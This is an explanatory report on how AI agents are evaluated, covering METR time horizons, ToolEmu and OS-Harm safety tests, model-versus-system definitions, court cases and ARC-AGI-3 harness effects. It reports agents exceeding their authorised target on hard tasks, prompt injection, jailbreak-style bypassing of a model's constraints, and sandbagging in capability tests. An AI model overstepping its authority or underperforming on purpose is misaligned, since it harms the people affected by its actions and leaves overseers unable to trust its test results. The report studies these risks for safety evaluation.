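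An agent can't repair an error it doesn't notice, and the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. It also can't undo every action. The office assistant can keep correcting a script, but it can't take back an email to a supplier. A repair rate measured on coding tasks may therefore greatly overestimate how often an agent that sends messages or makes payments can repair its errors.

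### METR's time horizons

METR measures an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. Task length is how long a human expert takes. The time horizon isn't how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR pays experienced professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs agents on the same tasks, checks for runs in which an agent cheated, and fits a curve for the probability of success on a task of length $t$:

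$$P(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve used in educational testing, $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% horizon. If $t = h$, the formula gives 50%. METR uses the same curve to find the 80% horizon.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, the test could no longer measure the leading models precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few very long tasks, and had often estimated how long those tasks take humans instead of measuring it. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were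 unreliable.

In its next update, published on 20 November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would grow tenfold each year, compared with a little more than threefold if it doubled every seven months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year had been 24 hours, with 40 hours at her 80th percentile.

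The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon, and more useful for deciding what an agent can do without review. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple model of the gap. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task (in human time), its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by $h$, the 50% horizon, so that $P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$. Its 80% horizon would then be $h \log_2(1/0.8)$, or about $0.32h$. The table compares this prediction with METR's figures, which for the three newer models are taken from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

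| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, constant failure rate | 80% horizon, METR | Source of METR's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 min | 18 min | 20 min | *The Ineliminable Anchor* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 1.6 h | 49 min | Metavert |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 1.9 h | 66 min | Metavert |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 3.9 h | 70 min | Metavert |

The prediction is close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but far too high for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimates are uncertain, and METR measured the older model on a different set of tasks. Even so, the newer models seem to fail at a fair number of short tasks while succeeding at some very long ones, so length is only part of what makes a task hard for an agent. This fits the pattern METR found in GPT-5.

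Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A steady doubling time therefore doesn't have to mean steady progress, because a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

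A long horizon is also weak evidence of how well a model does work that is hard to grade. Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and an answer that software can check, and they need no knowledge of a particular company or project. The November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff didn't find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

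### Harmful errors: ToolEmu and its successors

A success rate doesn't show what happens when an agent fails. The agent might stop and report the problem, or it might delete the wrong folder. Harmful errors are hard to test for because testers can't run an agent on real bank accounts, and building a realistic copy of every tool takes a lot of work.

ToolEmu avoids most of this work by using a language model to imitate the tools. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. When the agent requests a bank transfer, GPT-4 writes a plausible result based on a description of the tool and a record of what has happened so far, without running any banking software. In an adversarial version, GPT-4 also invents circumstances that are likely to bring out a dangerous mistake. Another copy of the model then reads the whole record and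 judges whether the agent did anything risky. The users in these tests mean no harm, but their instructions leave out important details. A user might ask an agent to free up disk space without mentioning which files matter.

The researchers wrote 144 test cases covering 36 sets of tools. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would be real failures outside the simulation. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases, according to the automatic judge. If the reviewers' figure applied to that agent, about 16% of its cases would contain a real failure, not counting any the judge missed.

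These numbers don't estimate how often agents cause harm in normal use, because the researchers chose cases to provoke mistakes and GPT-4 shaped the circumstances to do the same. The imitation can also be wrong. GPT-4 might return a result that a real bank's software never would, or leave out a file that the agent created ten steps earlier. The tests had no malicious users or attackers, so they didn't cover deliberate misuse or prompt injection. ToolEmu is probably most useful as a low-effort way to find possible problems that people can then investigate with real software.

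Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues (2025) moved to real software in *OS-Harm*, which runs in OSWorld's virtual machines. Its 150 tasks cover deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection, and harmful mistakes the model makes when nobody intends harm. The agents they tested, including ones built on o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, complied with many harmful requests and were fairly vulnerable to prompt injection, but took unsafe actions by mistake only occasionally. A language model still judges the results, and it agreed fairly well with human reviewers.

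In 2026, OpenAI compared several models on computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. All the models used the same generic scaffold, without the extra protections in OpenAI's products. GPT-6 Astra had a bad outcome in 2.4% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 9.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 11.5%, Claude Fable 5 in 18.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 22.0%. These rates can't be compared directly with ToolEmu's because the tasks are different.

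OpenAI also tested whether agents would exceed their authority when a task was very difficult or impossible. It designed this test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

Protections outside the model can also greatly reduce the risk of harm. OpenAI repeated the computer-use test with Auto-review, a safeguard in Codex that can block an agent's actions. The rate of bad outcomes fell from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra and from 22.0% to 4.3% for Sol. On these tasks, Sol was about five times as likely to cause a bad outcome without Auto-review as with it.

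## What to call a language model with tools

Someone who uses the office assistant might call it a large language model, an agent or a model. "Large language model" refers to only one component, the trained network, and mentions only text, although the assistant also reads scanned invoices and sends email. "Agent" suggests a person with delegated authority. "Model" can mean either the network or the whole product.

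Developers' own documents show the confusion over the word "model". OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but switched to "system card" with GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7 (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*). By then, their products included more than a network. Google DeepMind still used "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, even though the document covers safety filters in the product around the model.

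Loose names do little harm in conversation, but they cause more trouble when someone reports a test score, or when a law gives different duties to the maker of the model and the maker of the system.

### The neuro-scaffold proposal

On LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, one user complained that there was no good name for what AI companies are building. *A name for the things that AI companies are building* proposes "neuro-scaffold", meaning a program with two parts. The neural core is a generative model that takes a prompt and returns a response. The scaffold is an ordinary program that takes the response and produces a new prompt, perhaps after running some code or searching the web. If $f$ is the neural core and $g$ is the scaffold, each prompt $x_n$ leads to the next one without a person having to write it:

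$$x_{n+1} = g(f(x_n))$$

A basic chatbot isn't a neuro-scaffold, because a person reads each response and types the next prompt. Adding a memory feature or a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) doesn't make it one, since neither causes the software to run the model again. The office assistant is a neuro-scaffold, because its scaffold runs the model again after each tool call.

The proposal names a design instead of an ability so that people can settle disputes by reading the code. They can check whether a program feeds a model's outputs back to it, even if they never agree on whether it really "reasons". The post rejects "self-prompter" because "self" invites philosophical arguments, and because people can prompt themselves too.

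The definition works well for agents that use tools but less well for reasoning models, which the post also lists as probable neuro-scaffolds. A reasoning model can write all its intermediate steps in a single response. In that case, the only software that returns the text to the network is the routine that adds each new token to the input, which every chatbot has. If this routine counts as a scaffold, plain chatbots are neuro-scaffolds too, and if it doesn't, some reasoning models aren't neuro-scaffolds.

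Several people who replied wanted a common term but had doubts about "neuro-scaffold". One thought that "scaffold" implied a temporary structure, which the software often isn't. Another said that the term sounded like a scaffold made of neural material, and preferred "scaffolded LLM". Others had heard "harness" in the software industry, or expected "AI agent" to last even though it is very broad. One predicted that "neuro-scaffold" wouldn't take off because it is awkward to say and doesn't convey the loop or the program's connection to things it can act on. That person also wanted to ban the word "model" for neural networks in almost all contexts.

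The name is also too broad to help much in assessing risk, since it covers both a program that has a model redraft a poem five times and one that can make payments from a company's bank account.

### Which component gets the credit

In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, Trott is more concerned with claims about ability. If a language model does arithmetic reliably only with a calculator attached, someone who reads that "LLMs can do arithmetic" and builds a maths tutor from a bare model may be disappointed. The distinction also matters to researchers who want to know whether exposure to language is enough for learning to reason about other people's beliefs. A language model that passes tests of this skill is evidence that exposure is enough, but only if no other component helped it pass.

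Trott quotes the linguist Tal Linzen, who would reserve "LLM" for something like a network "trained with self-supervision only", which here means trained only to predict text. Under this definition, a network with an added Python interpreter is no longer an LLM. This gives scientists a clear rule, but it would exclude nearly every commercial chatbot, because developers also train chatbots on worked examples and with rewards.

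Zhang (2026), in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, prefers the much broader meaning the term had before the transformer, when a language model was any probabilistic function from text to text. By that definition, a scaffold that takes in text and returns text is a language model. Zhang's example is a scaffold that lets a network call itself repeatedly from inside a programming environment. A chatbot with a Python interpreter is therefore a language model for Zhang but not for Linzen. Both usages are consistent, so a test report needs to list the components whichever name it uses.

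Trott's term, "LLM-equipped software tool", leaves open where the tool ends. If it can search the web, is the whole web part of it? Trott compares this with a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which a man named Otto has a very poor memory and writes everything he learns in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does the job that memory does for other people.

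Trott suggests identifying the components that contributed to a particular behaviour. For the disputed invoice, these would include the model, the search tool and the supplier's page of rates, but not the rest of the web. This is a sensible way to explain a result afterwards, but it is less helpful for deciding what to test, because the company can't know in advance which pages the assistant will read.

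### The argument against "agent"

Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, objects to the word "agent" because of what it implies about responsibility. He argues in *Clanker* (2026) that in everyday use, an agent is someone who decides, negotiates and takes the blame. The word makes it easy to say "the agent decided" when something goes wrong. He thinks the responsibility stays with people. If his coding tool submits a change to someone's project, he submitted it, and if a company's tool deletes its database, the company is at fault.

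Ronacher's alternative is "clanker", which he likes because it sounds mechanical. Some readers took it for a slur, and he acknowledges that other people use it in racist jokes. He would stop using the word if that became its main meaning.

His worry about blame is reasonable, but the word "agent" doesn't have to shift it. Someone who appoints an agent is often legally liable for what the agent does on their behalf, so the word could equally remind users that they are responsible. "Agent" also has an older technical meaning. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, whether or not anyone has delegated authority to it.

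### Where the official definitions come from

Most official definitions of "AI system" trace back to the same textbook. Sun and colleagues searched three databases for papers since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They screened 896 papers and kept 37. They also searched more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies and other organisations by hand. In total, they found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms.

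Russell and Norvig's framework spread mainly through the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which adapted it in 2019 and treated "AI system" and "intelligent agent" as the same thing. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), NIST and the EU then drew on the OECD's work. The OECD in turn had the EU's draft law in mind when it revised its definition in 2024. Agreement among these bodies is convenient for companies that work in several countries, but it isn't independent evidence that the definition is good.

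The OECD also changed what it meant by "model". Under its 2019 definition, a model represents the system's surroundings. In a robot vacuum cleaner that keeps a map of the room, the model is the map, and a separate "operational logic" turns sensor readings into movements. In 2022 the OECD merged the two. Its diagram put "AI model" where the operational logic had been, while its text still described a model as a representation. By 2024, "model" could mean the map, the rule for choosing movements, or almost any function that turns inputs into outputs.

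The older meaning fits chatbots poorly. After its first stage of training, GPT-3 was a model in the older sense because it represented patterns in its training text. Further training made it less representative of that text. For example, offensive language was rarer in its output than in the text. People still called it a model, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the word now mostly means the component that supplies a system's knowledge and reasoning.

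The OECD stated that its definition of an AI system deliberately leaves out liability. The omission was fine for voluntary principles, but it is a weakness in the EU's AI Act, which uses similar wording and has to set out who owes which duties.

### Where the model ends

Sun and colleagues count only the "trained parameters and their architecture" as the model. They treat the interface, the configuration and any other components as part of the system but not the model. Their test for whether something belongs to the model is whether it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. Architecture is an exception because it contains no trained parameters, but the parameters can't produce an output without it.

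The table applies this test to parts that the office assistant might have.

| Part | Belongs to the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No | It is text that the model receives as input |
| Temperature | No | It is a setting |
| Adapter | Yes | It consists of trained parameters |
| Database that the assistant searches | No | It holds data, though it can be part of the system |
| Filter with a list of banned words | No | People wrote the rules |
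| Filter with a trained classifier | In some cases | It contains trained parameters |

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes how an existing network behaves. In the common method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer leaves a matrix $W$ in the network unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, together they contain 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. A developer can store and share the adapter separately, but it does nothing without the original network, so Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model.

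They are less definite about trained filters, but another of their rules suggests an answer. Trained parts belong to one model if they work together to produce a single output and can't produce it separately. A classifier that reads a finished email and decides whether to block it can work without the main network, so it is probably best described as a second model in the same system. By the same rule, an image encoder and the language model attached to it are one model, because neither can answer a question about a picture without the other.

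This boundary depends on how someone makes a change, whatever its effect. If the company wants the assistant to write blunter emails to suppliers who are late paying refunds, it could add a sentence to the system prompt, which changes only the system, or train an adapter, which changes the model. The emails might be identical either way. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards while much larger updates may have less effect, and they don't try to settle when a modified model becomes a new one.

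They also do not specify whether an agent's tools are part of the system. This is a serious gap for the office assistant, because much of what could go wrong involves the mailbox.

Their advice on drafting laws avoids some of these problems. If a company sells a network with filters and calls the package a "model", it should still have a model provider's duties. If a law needs to cover more than the technical term does, legislators should extend its scope explicitly instead of using the word more loosely. They could also coin a new term. For example, a rule about software that runs a model repeatedly without human input could use something close to the definition of a neuro-scaffold.

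### Did the names matter in court?

Sun and colleagues apply their definitions to three legal disputes. To see whether a name affected the outcome, it helps to ask whether the same facts under a different label would have led to a different result.

AlienChat was a Chinese app for chatting with AI companions. Its developers connected it to a language model from abroad and charged for membership. According to the Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (扬子晚报, 2026), it had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid a total of more than 3.6 million yuan. Police examined 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of the chats (29%) as obscene.

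The developers argued that the language model could already write such material and that their app only gave people access to it. Prosecutors had charged them only with disseminating the material, but in September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted them of producing obscene materials for profit. One received four years in prison and the other 18 months. The court found that they had rewritten the system prompt "to bypass the ethical constraints" of the model, as quoted in The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). According to Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, the court held AI service providers responsible as producers of what their services generate.

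The developers appealed, and the appeal court gave its final judgment on 3 December 2026. It changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" but left both sentences unchanged (Liu [刘], 2026, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*).

Sun and colleagues, writing before the appeal judgment, say that their definitions support the conviction because the developers changed the system's behaviour without modifying the model. But if the developers had changed the model by training an adapter to remove its restraints, the court would probably still have convicted them, because they would still have deliberately made the app produce obscene chats. The distinction between model and system helps to describe what they did, but it probably didn't change the result.

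In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily restricted ChatGPT. One of its objections was that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train the underlying model. The order applied to the system, although this objection concerned the model. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI gave users more information and more control over their data. OpenAI did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated the personal data used in training.

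A different label would have made little difference here, because OpenAI provided both the model and the system. It could have mattered if a small Italian company had been running a chatbot on OpenAI's model, because that company could have rewritten its privacy notice but not retrained GPT-3.5. Even with the right label, the Garante would have faced the technical problem that developers can't easily remove one person's data from trained parameters.

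Clearview AI sells facial recognition software that converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, called a faceprint, and looks for similar faceprints in a database. By 2024 the database covered more than 50 billion images collected from public websites. In 2022, Clearview settled a lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union. It agreed to deny most private organisations in the United States access to the database, and to deny access to anyone in Illinois for five years. It could still sell the recognition algorithm without the database. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia decided that the faceprints were themselves biometric data about identifiable people, and barred the company from operating.

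In this case, how people divided up the product did affect the outcome. If the settlement had treated the algorithm and the database as inseparable, Clearview could not have kept selling the algorithm to private companies in the United States. The terms "model" and "system" had little effect on this, and Sun and colleagues attribute the differences between countries mainly to their privacy laws. The researchers' definitions would make the American division harder to defend. They assign questions about training data to the model, and they describe Clearview's system as trained on images taken from websites. An objection to how Clearview collected those images would then also apply to the algorithm, even when Clearview sells it without the database.

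## How added software changes test scores: ARC-AGI-3

The ranking of products on a test can depend on whether the test measures a model or a system. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of puzzle games, when both ran in the same simple software, but Astra came first when the software suited OpenAI's models. This effect matters more in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score can lead a developer to release a model with weaker safeguards.

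### What the test measures

ARC Prize, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released the ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. No instructions explain the controls or how to win, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so players have to work out the rules by experimenting.

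The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level, let $h$ be the human baseline, which is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it, and let $a$ be the number the AI used. The level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1/15 for the first to 5/15 for the last. An AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it needs twice the baseline number of actions on each of those levels, it scores 10%. The final score is the average over all the games.

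ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game as actions, not reasoning or tool calls. An agent that can write a simulation of the game can therefore try out hundreds of plans in it without lowering its score.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person scores 100%. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the test if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 separate, unpublished games. When it launched the test, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on those.

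### A threefold gain without retraining

At first, ARC Prize's official scores came from a setup with as little added software as possible. Every model received the same short prompt and no tools. ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, and then tried the harnesses on the other public games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that scores achieved with such harnesses partly measure the intelligence of the people who designed them.

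OpenAI objected to the official setup in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. Its staff looked through the model's attempts and found that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

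OpenAI changed two settings to keep the model's reasoning and to summarise old messages (compaction) instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. The model's parameters were the same in both runs.

Gains of this kind are not new. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after the main training, such as tools, better prompts, scaffolds and choosing the best of several answers. To compare them, they estimated how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. If $f(C)$ is the score of a model trained with compute $C$, and a technique raises that score to $f^*(C)$, the compute-equivalent gain is the number $k$ for which

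$$f(kC) = f^*(C)$$

For most of the techniques, $k$ was more than 5, and for some it was more than 20. Extra training, where a technique needed it, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These estimates came from published results on particular benchmarks, so a technique with a gain of 20 on one task might do nothing on another. OpenAI's result shows that changes to the surrounding software could still make a large difference in 2026, though it isn't in the same units.

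ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. The neutrality of the official software remained in dispute, since it may have used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked some of the features of Claude's.

### Two harnesses and two rankings

ARC Prize now publishes two kinds of score and explains the difference in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations. For Astra, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, as OpenAI had done with Sol. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, models don't get web search or a code interpreter unless the published configuration includes them.

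The organisation ran GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
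| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning, and the run was slightly cheaper. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

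In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026). ARC Prize's *Results* page, which gives one score per model, lists 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Fable 5.2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the 100% to a provider adapter. The *Results* page doesn't label Fable's harness, but 97.72% is so far above 79% that it probably came from an adapter too.

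| | Standard harness | Best result listed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | **79%** | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | **100%** |

Fable therefore ranks first if we treat the Standard score as the model's score, but Astra ranks first if we compare systems. Astra's lead is weak evidence that it is the better system, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, and GPT-6 Astra with the adapter scored more than a point lower at maximum effort than at high effort. The test also can't rank products once several of them score close to 100%.

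Fable's lead of about nine points is larger, but it isn't purely a difference between two networks, because the Standard harness still includes a prompt, an interface and a rule about what the model may remember. Harding and Sharadin would count software that stays the same in every test as part of the model. "Model score" is therefore a defensible name, but the software still suits some models better than others. A model trained to rely on its earlier private reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning. Some of Fable's lead may therefore come from keeping better notes, which is a useful skill, rather than from being better at the puzzles.

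Comparing one kind of score with the other causes a worse error. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including The Next Web's own coverage, according to its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's score came from the standard setup and Astra's from the adapter. When both models use the standard setup, Astra still scores about 55 points higher, which is a large improvement. The other 37 points of the 92-point difference come from switching to the adapter.

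### Why a dangerous ability can look absent

Setting up a puzzle test poorly makes a product look less able than it is, which mostly hurts the company selling it. In a test for a dangerous ability, the same mistake makes the product look safer than it is.

Testers use elicitation to prevent this. Let $s(m,h)$ be the score of model $m$ with setup $h$, and let $H$ be all the setups that a determined user could build or download. If testers try setups $h_1$ to $h_k$ from that set, then, leaving luck aside,

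$$\max_{i \le k} s(m,h_i) \le \max_{h \in H} s(m,h)$$

Although a high score shows that a model has an ability, a model with a low score may still have it and need a different setup to show it. If a developer had decided to add safeguards to any model that scored at least 30% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen well below that threshold with the official software and above it with OpenAI's two settings.

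Under-elicitation has several common causes. The model may refuse a harmful request, even though a user with a jailbreak could get an answer. It may lack a tool that any attacker would have, or forget what it learned 50 steps earlier. It could also underperform on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. To avoid refusals, developers test a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to comply with requests that the released version would refuse.

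The number of attempts matters as well. If a model has probability $p$ of succeeding at a task each time, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.1$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 72% in 12 attempts and 96% in 30. These figures apply to a hacker who can try again unnoticed and needs only one success, while the one-attempt figure is more relevant for someone who gets a single chance. Attempts at the same task aren't fully independent, as METR's results for GPT-5 showed, so testers should measure the success rate over repeated attempts instead of calculating it from the one-attempt rate.

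A weak setup can also make a model look less capable at hacking than it is. Booz Allen (2026), an American defence and technology contractor, compared the hacking abilities of 18 models, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th. When the company connected Sonnet to hacking tools through an attack harness, it rivalled the top-ranked model, Claude Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen concluded that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". The company sells cybersecurity services, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, but its conclusion fits what happened on ARC-AGI-3. The result for Sonnet doesn't show how the other models would rank with the same harness.

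### What developers disclose about elicitation

In a November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, looked at what eight developers disclose about elicitation in their tests for dangerous capabilities. It found descriptions of elicitation methods from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

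The three that did disclose their methods gave varying amounts of detail. Anthropic said it had revised its prompts after analysing failures in tests related to weapons. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts at each cybersecurity task. OpenAI said it had used specially trained versions of GPT-5, scaffolding and prompting "where relevant", in the institute's words, but didn't specify which techniques it had used in which tests, so a low score on any one of them is hard to interpret.

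The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Meta and xAI had also disclosed some of their methods by July 2026. The table shows which developers described three of the main techniques for at least some of their tests.

| Developer and model | More computation or attempts | Tools or scaffolding | Version with fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
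| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | – |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | – | – | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral | – | – | – |

Entries marked "yes" can differ greatly. Meta reported results on a set of hacking challenges for one to 30 attempts, while OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if one of 12 attempts succeeded. Some of Google DeepMind's entries come from its report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's entry in the last column refers to versions it gave to outside researchers.

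The institute relies mainly on what companies publish and can't check their statements, so the table measures disclosure and is only weak evidence of how good the tests were. A developer that disclosed nothing may have elicited its model's abilities well, but outsiders can't tell whether a low score means the model lacks the ability or the testers gave up early.

### A fixed setup or the best possible one

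ARC Prize argues that a fixed, simple setup lets people compare models under the same conditions. If every model gets the same interface, nobody can raise a score by hiring better engineers to build the harness. ARC Prize also thinks that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games without special help, just as the human testers did without a code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

OpenAI prefers the settings it uses in its own products. This suits a customer who wants to know how well a product will work, but it doesn't show the most someone could get out of the model. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a more advanced harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote four programs to plan routes, handle combat and patrols, and check its predictions against the game.

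A best-effort setup shows what a determined user, even one outside the developer, could achieve with a model. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but it completed all the levels in a harness from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to The Next Web. But the result also depends on the testers' skill, time and budget, so two laboratories' best efforts are comparable only if both put in similar work. ARC Prize's early experiments showed that even a very good harness for one task may be useless for another.

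Decisions about safeguards should give more weight to the best-effort result, because an attacker has no reason to use the standard setup. The EU's Code of Practice similarly expects testers to elicit a model's capabilities as well as likely misusers could. A fixed setup is still useful as an early warning. If a new model scores much higher than the last one in the same software, the developer has good reason to test it more thoroughly, even if both scores are low.

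Suppose the company with the office assistant reads that its model "failed a test of breaking into a corporate network". To use this result, the company needs to know which version of the model the testers ran, with how much reasoning effort, which tools it had, and what the scaffold kept between steps. It also needs to know whether the testers had removed the model's refusals, how many attempts they allowed, the budget for each attempt, and whether they developed their setup on the same tasks. For example, ARC Prize has published a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves.

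A report of a negative result should also show whether extra attempts, tools and computation improved the success rate. If the rate was still rising when the testers stopped, as GPT-6 Astra's was at the highest effort settings in the Standard harness, the budget may have been too small. If the extra resources made no difference, the model is more likely to lack the ability, though it might still succeed with a better scaffold.

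Published results also need a record of changes. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. One of them, Astra's hallucination rate (the share of its answers that contained made-up information), went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which supplies training data, told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version, the harness and the grading are all still changing. He suggested that companies should have to say what changed whenever they revise a published score.

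## Lists of harms: from text models to agents

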